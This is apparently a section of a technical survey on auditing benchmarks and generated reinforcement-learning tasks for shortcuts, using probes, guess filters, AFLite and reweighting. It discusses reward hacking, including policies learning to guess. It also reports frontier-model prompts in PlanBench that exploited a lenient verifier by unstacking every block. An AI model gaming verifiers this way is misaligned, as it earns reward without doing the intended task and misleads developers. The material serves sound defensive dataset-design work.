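In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied cross-validated probes to benchmarks for models that take images or video. The probe in their Test-set Stress-Test gets the text of each question and its answer options, but not the image or video that the question is supposed to require. These benchmarks test vision and aren't generated reasoning puzzles, but two of them, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, build their questions from templates, as puzzle generators do.

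VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, such as how many objects of a given kind there are or how large an object is. More than half of the counting questions have the answer 2. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that mention one.

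One version of the test uses a random forest on hand-made features, which trains in seconds. The features include the kinds of object in the question and statistics of the answers in the training folds, such as the average size of each kind of object. The forest scored 43.0 percent on VSI-Bench, against 34.0 percent for always giving the most frequent answer to each type of question. On CV-Bench it scored 56.1 percent, against 41.8 percent for chance.

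A developer can also check which features the forest relied on. For VSI-Bench's questions about the size of an object, nearly all of the feature importance (0.968 out of 1) fell on the average size of that kind of object. Dishwashers in the benchmark average 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3 cm, so a solver can estimate their size without watching the video. Ceiling lights average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm, which would make their sizes much harder for the forest to predict. The developer could drop the dishwashers or find ones that vary more in size.

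Features computed from answers can leak the answer to the question being scored. For instance, "how often is this question's correct answer correct for this pair of objects?" takes the held-out answer as an input, although it sounds like a statistic about the training folds. Brown and colleagues exclude several features of this kind and suggest checking for them by shuffling the answers in the held-out fold, which should not change any feature.

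The main version of the test fine-tunes a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text, which takes about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench on one GPU. The model can already answer some questions from its earlier training, such as roughly how big a dishwasher is, so the researchers also score it without fine-tuning. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the model learned from patterns in the benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model assigns to the correct option. For numerical questions, close answers get partial credit.

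| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on the other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice only | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |

(The gains come from unrounded scores, so some differ by 0.1 from the difference between the columns.)

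MMStar is the control because its designers chose questions that need the image, so a probe trained without the image should learn little. Training raised the probe's score by 5.4 points on MMStar and by more than twice as much on VSI-Bench. Before training, the model did about equally badly on MMStar and on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so a developer who tested only the untrained model would have thought the two benchmarks were equally resistant to shortcuts.

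MMMU, whose questions require a lot of specialist knowledge, shows the opposite problem. Fine-tuning hardly changed the score, but GPT-4o, a much stronger model, correctly answered 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions without seeing the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that models mostly answer these questions from knowledge they already have. A small gain from training therefore doesn't show that a benchmark's questions require the images.

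The exact gains are less certain than the table suggests. The gain on MMMU is 5.4 points instead of roughly zero if one counts how often the model's top choice is correct. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of a letter, and the researchers gave these answers chance credit. Marking them wrong would raise the gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points, because it would then include learning the answer format. VSI-Bench has several questions about each scene, but keeping each scene in one fold lowered the language model's gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. The forest fell more, from 43.0 to 38.8 percent.

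Another experiment in the same paper comes closest to training on a generator. The researchers used VSI-Bench's templates to make 10,000 new questions about other scenes, and fine-tuned a video model on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without it (from 25.9 to 44.7). The new questions had different scenes but the same regularities, as happens when a generator gets a new seed, so the model could learn the shortcuts without access to any test question. But this was supervised training, in which the model learns directly from the correct answers. In RLVR, the policy has to produce an answer before it can be rewarded for it, so it might not learn the same patterns.

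Applying the method to text puzzles takes care. Brown and colleagues' probe is not given the image, so it has to be using something else, but the prompt of a generated text puzzle contains all the necessary information. A language model fine-tuned on thousands of leg-counting puzzles would learn how many legs each animal has and score high on held-out puzzles through the intended reasoning. To work as a baseline solver, a probe must lack something the intended reasoning needs. The developer can limit it to surface counts, as Koussios and colleagues did with their Petri nets, or hide the most important lines of the prompt.

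### Eight guesses

Filtering with a language model that needs no extra training takes even less work. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on a language model trained by reinforcement learning, describes such a filter. The Kimi team noticed that some difficult problems have answers that are easy to guess, so a verifier rewards responses with faulty reasoning. They excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions. For general question-answering tasks, they asked a model to guess the answer without writing any reasoning, and dropped any prompt it answered correctly within eight attempts.

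The team measured difficulty separately, by how often a model got the prompt right in ten ordinary attempts. A prompt can be difficult by that measure and still be guessable.

According to the report, eight attempts were enough to remove most of the "easy-to-hack" prompts. That is hard to interpret without an independent way of saying which prompts were easy to hack. Luck alone would remove a lot of prompts if there are few possible answers. Suppose there are m equally likely answers and the guesses are independent. The chance that at least one of the eight is right is

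1 − (1 − 1/m)⁸

*See2Think* uses a stricter rule for a related filter. *See2Think* (2026) is about whether models make use of images while they reason. It removes a question if a model that sees only a written description of the image answers correctly in at least three of five trials. The model may reason in this test, but the same arithmetic applies to lucky guesses:

| Possible answers | Right at least once in 8 | Right at least 3 times in 5 |
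|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 50% |
| 3 | 96% | 21% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 57% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.001% |

The truth-teller puzzle with two islanders has four possible answers, so the Kimi filter would remove about 90 percent of its instances even if the task contained no shortcut. The remaining 10 percent would be no better than the instances removed. If a task has 100 possible answers, a prompt that fails the filter is much more likely to be flawed.

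A real model's guesses are neither uniform nor independent. A model that gives the same answer every time has effectively made one guess, while a model that tries eight of ten possible answers will include the right one 80 percent of the time. Filtering with a biased guesser can also make the dataset worse. Suppose a yes-or-no task is evenly balanced and the model always guesses "yes". The filter then removes every instance whose answer is "yes" and keeps only those whose answer is "no". This creates a shortcut, because always answering "no" now earns full reward, whereas before filtering it was right only half the time.

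One improvement is to compare the number of correct guesses with what luck would produce. With four possible answers, a uniform guesser gets five or more right out of eight less than 3 percent of the time, so a threshold of five would keep most instances that the model only guessed by luck. This threshold wouldn't help with the model that always answers "yes", which is right all eight times on half the instances. The developer should recount the answers after any filtering.

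### Is guessing itself a problem?

Even if there is no regularity to exploit, a task with four possible answers rewards a quarter of blind guesses. Whether GRPO then teaches the policy to guess depends on how often its careful responses are right. If they are right 60 percent of the time, guesses score below average and become less likely, but if the puzzles are so hard that careful responses are right only 10 percent of the time, guesses score above average and become more likely. Small answer spaces should therefore do the most harm on the hardest instances.

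*Kimi k1.5* also describes a length reward that favours shorter responses among the correct ones to a prompt. This makes the problem worse, because a short lucky guess then earns a higher reward than a long, correct derivation.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, warns that guessable questions can teach the model to guess in its written reasoning, which holds back the growth of longer reasoning until the model "degenerates to a guess-based policy". The report offers this as a reason for filtering, not as an experimental result, but the claim is consistent with the arithmetic above.

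### Later versions of the filter

For an early stage of supervised training, the Qwen team removed questions that an earlier model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, could answer correctly without written reasoning (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). They wanted to avoid "superficial guessing" and keep problems that need deeper thought. They stated different criteria for the reinforcement learning questions that followed, which had to be new, learnable, as challenging as possible and varied in subject.

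Six months later the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) combined direct answering with a partial-input test. From its maths problems with pictures, the team discarded any that a text model could solve without the picture and with its thinking mode off. Solving a problem this way is stronger evidence of a fault than direct answering alone, because the model lacks both the picture and the chance to reason. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made guessability one of three criteria for choosing maths problems for reinforcement learning, along with difficulty and whether a program can verify the answer.

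The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a different approach, which looks at the question as well as at what a model does with it. Reflection started with more than a million maths and science questions and removed those whose answers someone could guess without doing the work. This included:

- yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and questions whose wording supplies a short list of candidates
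- questions that leave few possible answers, such as the rank of a matrix
- questions whose answer is unusually common across the whole collection, such as 0, 1 or π
- questions that a memorised definition or formula answers
- questions that accidentally reveal the answer

Several of these resemble the hand-written baselines of the previous section. They give a reason for each removal, so a developer can check whether it was justified. But they will miss any pattern that isn't on the list, even though eight guesses from a language model might catch it.

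Reflection also filtered web-search questions by comparing models. It kept a question only if a strong model's success rate was at least 12.5 percentage points above a weak model's, or if the weak model never succeeded. If both models can only guess, they should do about equally well, so this rule would tend to remove questions that can only be guessed. The report gives another reason for the rule, which is that questions on which the weak model does better often have wrong reference answers.

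### Keeping tasks that reward more reasoning

A developer can make the same comparison on a whole task by running one model with little reasoning and again with more, then checking whether the score rises. Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) chose the benchmarks in *RLPE* this way. They ran gpt-oss-20b at its available reasoning-effort settings and kept benchmarks where more effort raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 points or more. These include two that have generators: Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, and PlanBench, which is about stacking blocks.

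The researchers were training one model to write prompts for another, and thought that prompts mostly help by guiding the reasoning. Their screen wasn't meant to find shortcuts, but it would catch a task that a model can do just as well by answering immediately.

Finding a numbered record in a long list would easily pass a test that requires thinking to raise accuracy by 10 or 15 points. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a Qwen model got 13.0 percent of these questions right without thinking and 97.7 percent with it. When the task was to count the records in a category, the same model went from 32.3 to 96.0 percent and a Gemma model from 30.3 to 61.7. The gain on counting was about twice as large for Qwen as for Gemma, so whether a task passes can depend on which model the developer uses.

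A task can also pass while containing many bad instances, because the screen uses the average score. If a model can guess the answers to half the instances, and reasoning raises its score on the other half from 0 to 40 percent, the overall score rises by 20 points. A score that doesn't rise with reasoning doesn't prove that a task is guessable, since the task may be too hard for this particular model even with more reasoning.

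In the PlanBench task, the solver is given an arrangement of blocks and must find a series of moves that produces another. The usual version accepts any valid plan, however long. After training, Singhal and colleagues found that many of the prompts written by frontier models exploited this by telling the solver to put every block on the table and then build the goal from scratch, which always works and requires much less planning. When the researchers switched to a version that accepts only the shortest plans, accuracy with the prompts from two frontier models fell by 23.0 and 20.3 points.

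This is a shortcut only if the designer wanted short plans. Either way, the screen couldn't have revealed it, because listing all the moves takes many steps, and a model is likely to do it more accurately if it can keep track of the blocks in writing. Many greedy methods similarly replace the intended reasoning with an easier procedure that still benefits from being written out, so accuracy rises with effort and the task looks sound.

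### When a direct answer is not a shortcut

The main objection to using language models as baseline solvers is that nobody can see how they got the answer. If a program scores 60 percent by always answering "on", its method is obvious. But a language model that immediately answers 16 when asked how many legs two sheep and two dogs have may have picked a common answer or calculated 4 × 4 inside the network. The network does a great deal of computation before it produces the first token, so it can do the intended reasoning without writing it out. A model's success at answering directly is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than the success of a simple rule.

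*Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a model that normally reasons at length, could correctly answer 32.1 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen visual questions without reasoning first. The Kimi filter would classify such questions as easy to hack. The paper treats them as evidence that the model overthinks, and aims to train it to reason less on them. Each interpretation could be right for some questions, but the success rate doesn't show which one applies to a given question.

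A model can compute only so much without writing out its reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) finds that models' internal states during written reasoning mostly support the next local step and don't contain a plan for the whole solution, though on simpler tasks they may already hold a rough version of the answer at the start. A correct direct answer to a sum is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. If a model keeps giving correct direct answers to puzzles that need ten steps, each depending on the last, a shortcut becomes a much better explanation. The number of steps a model can manage without writing them out will differ between models and may grow as they improve.

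The developer also has to make sure that the model really did answer directly. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested models with their thinking mode off or at its minimum, and found that on multiple-choice and open-ended questions they still wrote out inferences. Gemini never gave an answer with nothing else around it, even on yes-or-no questions. An instruction not to reason is therefore not enough. Brown and colleagues allowed at most ten tokens, which leaves little room for working. (Researchers have also trained models by reinforcement learning to answer directly, as in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026).)

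Two further checks can help separate silent reasoning from a shortcut. The developer can remove a fact that the solution depends on, as the Qwen3-VL filter does with the picture. If the model still answers correctly well above the chance rate, it can't have computed the answers properly. The developer can also make the puzzles longer, because silent reasoning should get worse as the number of steps grows, while a fixed answer or a copied line may work as well as before.

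A model's wrong answers can also show how it solves a task. In the coin puzzle, the greedy rule uses one coin too many for targets such as 6 and 10. If a model makes the same mistakes on most of the targets where the rule fails, that is good evidence that it also uses the rule on the targets it gets right.

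## Scoring, removing and down-weighting flagged instances

An audit flags an instance when a baseline solver answers it correctly. The developer can delete flagged instances or reduce their weight in training. This is hard to do well because many flags come from lucky guesses, and the instances left after deletion can be easier to exploit than the original task.

### How many flags are luck

Suppose every instance of a task has four options, and a shortcut solves 10 percent of the instances. A baseline that solves those and guesses on the rest will also get a quarter of the other 90 percent right. It therefore flags 32.5 percent of the instances, but the shortcut solves only 31 percent of those. Deleting every flagged instance would remove more than two sound instances for each faulty one.

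Adding more rules increases the number of clean instances flagged by chance. If twenty independent rules each have a 5 percent chance of solving an instance that contains no shortcut, the chance that at least one solves it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. A developer who deletes every instance that any rule solves would lose nearly two thirds of a clean task.

A rule flags fewer instances by luck if it can abstain. The rule that copies the result of a matching trial, for example, should return no answer when no trial matches. If a baseline has to guess, the developer can run it several times with fresh guesses. In the four-option example, flagging only the instances that it gets right in all three runs reduces the flags to 11.4 percent of instances, and 88 percent of those flags are correct.

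To judge a whole task, the developer can subtract the luck from the average:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

The corrected score is 0 for pure guessing, 1 for perfect accuracy, and negative for anything worse than guessing. The four-option baseline gets (0.325 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.10. This equals the true share of faulty instances only because the baseline either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. The correction also makes scores comparable across tasks. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a rescaling of this kind because its tests have different chance rates, such as one half for yes-or-no judgments and one fifth for five-option questions. An accuracy of 60 percent becomes 0.20 on the first and 0.50 on the second.

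When some answers are more common than others, "chance" can mean several things. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) distinguishes guessing evenly from guessing each answer as often as it occurs. In the detector task, where "on" is correct 60 percent of the time and the other two answers 20 percent each, even guessing scores 33 percent, proportional guessing scores 44 percent, and always answering "on" scores 60 percent. A rule with 60 percent accuracy has a corrected score of 0.40, 0.29 or 0 against these three baselines, respectively. Even guessing is the right baseline for checking whether the task is exploitable at all, and the constant answer is the right one for checking whether a rule relies on anything besides the skew.

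The best of many baselines also looks better than it is. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, calculate the expected score of the luckiest of several random guessers. On 100 yes-or-no questions, the best of ten guessers averages 57.5 percent. They tested language models using the best of up to 200 prompts, and 22 percent of the results that beat ordinary chance did not beat the luckiest guesser's expected score. A developer who tries 200 rules on a small batch and reports the best one has the same problem. A bigger batch fixes this, since with 1,000 questions it takes more than 10,000 guessers for the best to average 57.5 percent.

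### Scoring settings instead of single instances

The curator of a fixed dataset has to decide about each instance separately because the instances can't be replaced. Generated instances can be, so the developer can instead score a region of the generator's settings, such as all detector puzzles with three objects and five trials. With ten thousand four-option instances from one region, a guessing baseline's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. A shortcut that solves 2 percent of them would add 1.5 points, which is enough to detect even though nobody could tell which of the baseline's correct answers were luck.

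A property of the finished instance can also define a region. If the developer separates the detector puzzles that contain a matching trial from those that don't, the copying rule might score 100 percent on the first group and no better than chance on the second. The developer can then remove the whole first group. In the coin puzzle, each set of coin values is a region, since the greedy rule always works with some sets and sometimes fails with others.

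When a developer tests many regions, some will look suspicious by chance. If each clean region has a one in twenty chance of being flagged, 200 of them will produce about ten false alarms. Retesting those ten with a new seed should clear nearly all of them.

Some generators run baselines on each instance before releasing it. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) does this for Minesweeper boards with six mines and a turn limit. A constraint solver first confirms that the board can be finished by deduction alone. Two policies then play it, both opening only provably safe squares. The naive policy picks among these at random, while the heuristic policy prefers squares likely to reveal a large empty area. The generator keeps a board only if the heuristic policy finishes within the limit and the naive one doesn't.

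This removes boards that correct but aimless play would solve. However, the naive policy's failure is partly luck, so a board it solves half the time has an even chance of passing a test based on a single run. The heuristic policy has also solved every remaining board, so a model can earn full reward by playing no better than this heuristic, which is fine if the designer wanted to teach it.

### AFLite

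The best-known filtering algorithm for fixed datasets is AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering). *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for a collection of pronoun puzzles. In one, a monkey plays with some balls and ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting, and the solver must say what "them" refers to. Crowdworkers wrote the puzzles in pairs that differ by a word or two (here "exciting" or "dull") and have different answers.

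The researchers first fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 of the puzzles, which they then discarded, and used it to turn each remaining puzzle into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The algorithm then works like this:

1. Train a simple linear classifier on the embeddings of 10,000 randomly chosen puzzles and have it answer the others. Do this 64 times with different random choices.
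2. Give each puzzle a bias score, which is the share of correct answers among the classifiers that did not train on it.
3. Delete the 500 puzzles with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 0.75.
4. Go back to step 1 with the puzzles that remain. Stop when a round deletes fewer than 500, or when too few are left to train on.

About 12,000 of 44,000 puzzles remained after AFLite's filtering. AFLite had detected a pattern of sentiment in which a positive word like "exciting" describes the thing a monkey loved. Filtering by associations between single words and answers barely reduced this pattern. The effect was measured by the KL divergence between the embeddings of puzzles with the first answer and those with the second, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. It fell from 2.53 to 0.12 with AFLite, compared with 2.51 after random deletion and 2.42 after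 the single-word filter. The drop is large, but the same embedding had guided the deletions, so it mostly confirms that the algorithm worked as designed.

The deletions also broke up pairs, leaving about a third of the surviving puzzles without a partner. This loss matters because any rule that ignores the changed words must get one puzzle of each pair wrong.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested AFLite on data with a known shortcut. They made points in two concentric rings, which no straight line can separate, and gave 75 percent of the points an extra feature that revealed their ring. Across four versions with different gaps between the rings, a linear classifier scored 74 to 84 percent by using the extra feature, but only 51 to 53 percent, roughly chance, after filtering. A classifier that can draw curved boundaries fell much less,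 from a range of 84 to 97 percent to a range of 71 to 91 percent. The filter had removed most of the shortcut and left a task that a suitable method could still solve.

On SNLI, the language inference dataset, the picture is less clean. These are the accuracies in percent, where RoBERTa is the language model that also supplied the embeddings:

| Data | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | Humans |
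|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 training instances | 92.6 | 72.0 | 88.1 |
| Random 92,000 | 88.3 | 70.4 | 88.1 |
| 92,000 kept by AFLite | 62.6 | 48.5 | 77.8 |

Having less training data accounts for only a little of the drop. Repeating the rounds mattered too, since RoBERTa scored 72.1 percent when the researchers deleted equally many instances in a single pass with one model. But people also scored 10 points lower on the filtered data, so AFLite must have deleted instances that were simply easy. In one sound instance that it deleted, a man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand, and the solver has to say whether a man smiles. The filter also left many more "neutral" instances than "contradiction" ones, and this new skew may account for part of the 48.5 percent.

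Training on filtered data did help on the HANS test, which models that judge by shared words fail. With a milder filter that kept 182,000 instances, accuracy on HANS's three parts was 94, 46 and 39 percent, compared with 57, 20 and 14 percent for a random sample of the same size. On questions that need world knowledge, training on the random sample gave slightly higher accuracy (56 percent compared with 54). All of these results come from supervised training.

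AFLite's classifiers normally take the whole instance as input, so on a text puzzle the algorithm could delete sound instances that the classifiers solved by the intended reasoning.

### Iterative Bias Pruning

Brown and colleagues adapted AFLite to the probes they had trained on only the text of video questions, and called the method Iterative Bias Pruning. The developer sets a total number of questions to delete, a number to delete per round and a score threshold. Each round scores all the remaining questions, deletes the batch with the highest bias scores and trains new probes on the rest. The loop ends when the total is reached or no question scores above the threshold.

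VSI-Bench-Debiased is a version of VSI-Bench made by hand. Each type of question has its own filter, based on answer statistics. For example, the filter for size questions considers how close an object's size is to the average for its kind.

A model without the video is bound to do worse once the researchers have deleted the questions it could answer, so they looked at the gap between its score with the video and its score without. If pruning removes shortcuts and keeps the questions that need the video, the gap should widen, while deleting questions at random should leave it alone. For the video model they had fine-tuned on 10,000 generated questions, the gaps in points were:

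| Pruning method | Questions deleted | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |
| Automated, within each question type | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Random | 54% | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| Automated, within each answer format | 19.5% | 12.4 |

The hand-written filters did best, probably because they targeted cues that people already understood. With them, the score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and the score with the video from 57.1 to 48.7. The last row shows that a lower average bias score doesn't necessarily mean a wider gap between these two scores. Pruning steadily lowered the average bias score, as deleting the highest scores always does, but the gap was almost the same as after random deletion at that rate (12.2).

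The improvement also depends on the model tested. For Cambrian-S, another video model, the hand-written filters widened the gap from 19.2 to 26.0 points. For five other models, the gap changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points. Those five had lower scores without the video, so those scores may have had less room to fall.

The choice of questions to delete also depends on the probe. The language model marked 200 questions for deletion, the random forest marked 1,000, and 68 were on both lists. If the two choices were independent, about 39 would overlap. Brown and colleagues used slightly different scores for the two rankings, which explains some of the difference, but a developer can't treat either list as the set of faulty questions.

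Removing 54 percent of the questions makes a benchmark much smaller. A developer with a generator can replace them by making slightly more than twice as many instances and keeping those that pass the filter, but filtering still changes the mix of questions. The hand-written filters deleted 86 percent of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and 2 percent of the easy ones. To keep the original mix, the generator would have to produce about seven medium questions for each one kept.

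Brown and colleagues warn that pruning can also create new patterns in the answers, and they did not rerun their probes on the pruned benchmark.

### A filter that creates a shortcut

In one small example, the task is to delete as few numbers as possible from a list so that the rest increase from left to right, and then to say how many remain. In the list 3, 1, 2, 4, deleting the 3 leaves 1, 2 and 4, so the answer is 3. The solver is meant to search for the longest increasing subsequence, but four numbers have only 24 possible orders.

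One baseline always answers 2. Another counts record highs, the numbers larger than everything before them. In 3124 these are 3 and 4, so this baseline wrongly answers 2. Its answer is never too high, because the record highs form an increasing sequence.

| Correct answer | Orders | "Always 2" solves | Counting record highs solves | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 |
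| 3 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 13 | 17 | 3 |

Together the two baselines solve 21 orders. If a developer deletes them all, only 1423, 3124 and 4123 remain. The answer to all three is 3, so a policy can earn full reward by always answering 3. Before filtering, always giving the same answer was right at most 54 percent of the time.

Rerunning the baselines would reveal the new shortcut immediately, but deleting the instances they solve would leave none. Longer lists have far more orders and more possible answers, so they would rarely fail this completely, though the same problem can still occur to a lesser degree.

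Even filters unrelated to shortcuts can cause this. A developer might want every instance to have only one best solution, as Alam and Rastogi did for their scheduling task. Only ten of the 24 orders have a single longest increasing subsequence. Of these, six have the answer 3, three have the answer 2, and one has the answer 4. The filter therefore raises the accuracy of always answering 3 to 60 percent, while the accuracy of answering with the count of record highs drops from 71 to 50 percent.

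### Giving instances less weight

Down-weighting is gentler than deletion, since a lucky flag then costs an instance only some of its influence. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* gives training instance i the weight

w_i = 1 / (c_i^λ + ε)

where c_i is the confidence of a model that sees only the hypothesis, λ controls how strongly confidence matters, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With λ = 1, an instance on which that model is 90 percent confident gets a weight of about 1.1, and one on which it is 30 percent confident gets 3.3. If confidence means the probability of the model's favourite answer, there is a catch. An instance on which the model is confidently wrong also loses weight, although that instance teaches the main model that the shortcut fails. The bias score avoids this, because it is low when the probes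 get an instance wrong.

*REPAIR* (2019) adjusts the weights automatically. It trains a classifier to exploit the weighted dataset while shifting weight towards the instances the classifier gets wrong, until reweighting can't make the dataset any less exploitable. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) changes the training instead. It combines the main model's predictions with those of a model that uses only the shortcut, so the main model gains little by learning the shortcut too. At test time, the main model is used alone. This method needs a probability for every possible answer, which a policy that writes out its reasoning doesn't directly provide, so instance weights are easier to use in RLVR.

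To down-weight a suspicious instance in GRPO, the developer has to multiply its advantages by the weight after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, or make the instance less likely to appear. Applying the weight to the reward has no effect. Halving the reward, for example, halves both each response's distance from the group's average and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. A generator can make suspicious instances less likely to appear by computing a weight for each instance it produces and keeping the instance with a probability proportional to that weight.

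The aim is usually to reduce the shortcut's accuracy to chance. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) divides training data into instances that agree with a known bias and instances that contradict it, and weights each group by the inverse of its share. If a rule is right on 80 percent of the instances in a yes-or-no task, those instances get a weight of 1.25 and the others get 5. Each group then has half the total weight, so the rule's weighted accuracy is 50 percent. In a task with four options, the weights should make the rule right a quarter of the time. Reducing the accuracy to zero would be a mistake in the yes-or-no task, because the opposite of the rule's answer would then always be correct.

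Balancing the answers can make some heuristics more accurate. In the 24 orders, giving each of the four answers the same total weight sets the accuracy of every constant answer to 25 percent. But it also puts half of all the weight on 1234 and 4321, the only orders with the answers 4 and 1, respectively. Counting record highs solves both, so its accuracy rises from 71 to 84 percent.

Balancing the answers separately for each output of the baseline is better. Nine orders with two record highs have the answer 2, and two have the answer 3. Four orders with one record high have the answer 2, and one (4123) has the answer 3. If the two answers get equal weight within each of these groups, the number of record highs no longer helps predict the answer, and the best constant answer is right half the time. The developer has to leave out the other eight orders. Those with three record highs, for instance,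 all have the answer 3, so no weights can make that count uninformative. The order 4123 also gets as much weight as the four orders it is balanced against combined, which encourages memorisation, though longer lists would spread the weight over more orders.

Down-weighting therefore works only if the task contains instances where the shortcut fails. If the same objects always produce the same light, copying the result of a matching trial, as with the yellow cylinder, never fails. The developer then has to delete the instances with a matching trial or change how the generator makes them.

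An algorithm can balance many features at once if there are enough counterexamples. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) chose instance weights to reduce the link between 3,866 words and the answers. This worked on three datasets and failed on a fourth, MNLI. Of the 137 most suspicious words in SNLI, two became less balanced and the rest stayed the same or improved.

A developer who can't tell which instances are faulty can still cap the task's share of training. Suppose a task supplies 20 percent of the prompts and a baseline solves 60 percent of them. A policy could then collect up to 12 percent of all available reward by using the shortcut. Capping the task at 2 percent of the prompts reduces this to 1.2 percent. The policy may still learn the shortcut, but fewer updates reward it. Within a task, a cap on answer labels like the one in *Reasoning Core* similarly limits the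 reward for always giving the same answer.

### What pass rates miss

Developers already filter RLVR prompts by the policy's pass rate, the share of its responses to a prompt that are correct. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) describes discarding tasks that a model always or never solves as routine, and compares this practice to exam design, where a question that everyone passes or everyone fails does not show who is better. With GRPO, the policy also learns nothing from such prompts.

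*Act Wisely* (2026) samples eight responses per prompt and keeps the prompt only if some are correct and some are not. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) also samples eight, but drops the prompts that the model never solves and a random half of those it always solves. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) requires at least two correct and two incorrect responses, so with four samples exactly two must be correct. *RLPR* (2025), which uses rewards that can take any value between 0 and 1, drops prompts whose rewards vary too little and adjusts the threshold during training.

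Even without a filter, GRPO favours prompts with middling pass rates. *MCPO* (2026) explains that GRPO implicitly weights each prompt by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. The weight is 0.5 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and 0.3 for one it solves 10 or 90 percent of the time. According to *CurveRL* (2026), several newer methods also amount to weighting prompts by a function of the pass rate.

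A pass rate measures how often the policy solves a prompt, but not how it does so. Suppose the policy solves each of two detector puzzles in four of eight attempts. On the first, it reasons through every attempt but makes a mistake in four. On the second, it gets its four correct answers by copying a matching line and fails the other attempts. Both puzzles pass the filter and get the same weight, but training on the second teaches the policy to copy.

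Questions that the policy answers by pure guessing also pass. If a policy flips a coin on a yes-or-no question, its eight responses will include both correct and incorrect ones 99 percent of the time. Even requiring at least two of each would let 93 percent of such questions through. GRPO also gives these questions the largest possible weight, because their pass rate is one half.

Pass-rate filtering can even increase the share of instances that a shortcut solves. Suppose a shortcut solves 10 percent of the instances in a hard task, and the policy uses it often enough that all of those instances have a mix of correct and incorrect responses. Most of the other 90 percent are too hard for the policy, and only a fifth have a mix. The filter keeps only instances with mixed responses, which make up 10 percent of the original set from the first group and 18 percent from the second, so the shortcut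 solves 36 percent of the filtered training set.

Developers who already measure pass rates can easily add bias scores. A high pass rate with a low bias score suggests that the policy has learned the task or that the task was easy to begin with. Instances with a middling pass rate and a high bias score are the ones to worry about, because the policy learns most from them under GRPO and a baseline can solve them. Pass rates change as the policy learns, but a hand-written baseline's score stays the same until somebody changes the generator.

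### The filter model's own weaknesses

A filter built on a language model keeps the instances that are hard for that model. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran AFLite on the test data of four language tasks, using embeddings from 18 different models. Stronger filter models made the tests harder for all the tested models. On MNLI, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering, and none exceeded 45 percent after filtering with the strongest model. The choice of filter model also changed how the tested models ranked. A tested model usually dropped several places, and never rose, when it came from the same pretrained model as the filter.

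Some of the reshuffling is noise, since small differences decide the order when all the scores are close. But noise alone would sometimes have raised a model's rank when that model was used as the filter. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, acknowledges a similar dependence in its own screening, and the effect on its rankings is unknown.

Rankings matter less when the data are for training, but filtering still biases the data. A developer who filters with the starting policy gets a training set that over-represents the policy's own mistakes. If the policy has a favourite wrong answer, it could earn reward just by avoiding that answer. A policy from another model family may use shortcuts that the filter model did not. Using several unrelated baselines reduces both risks, but it also flags more instances that a baseline solved by luck.

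Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters kept more of the instances on which human annotators disagreed. Generated puzzles have no annotators, but a bug can give them wrong answer keys. A baseline that solves such a puzzle correctly will not match the key, so the filter keeps the instance. If 1 percent of instances have wrong keys, a filter that deletes 90 percent of the sound instances and none of the faulty ones raises that share to 9 percent. Checking some of the instances that survive every filter by hand is therefore worthwhile.

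### What balancing cannot remove

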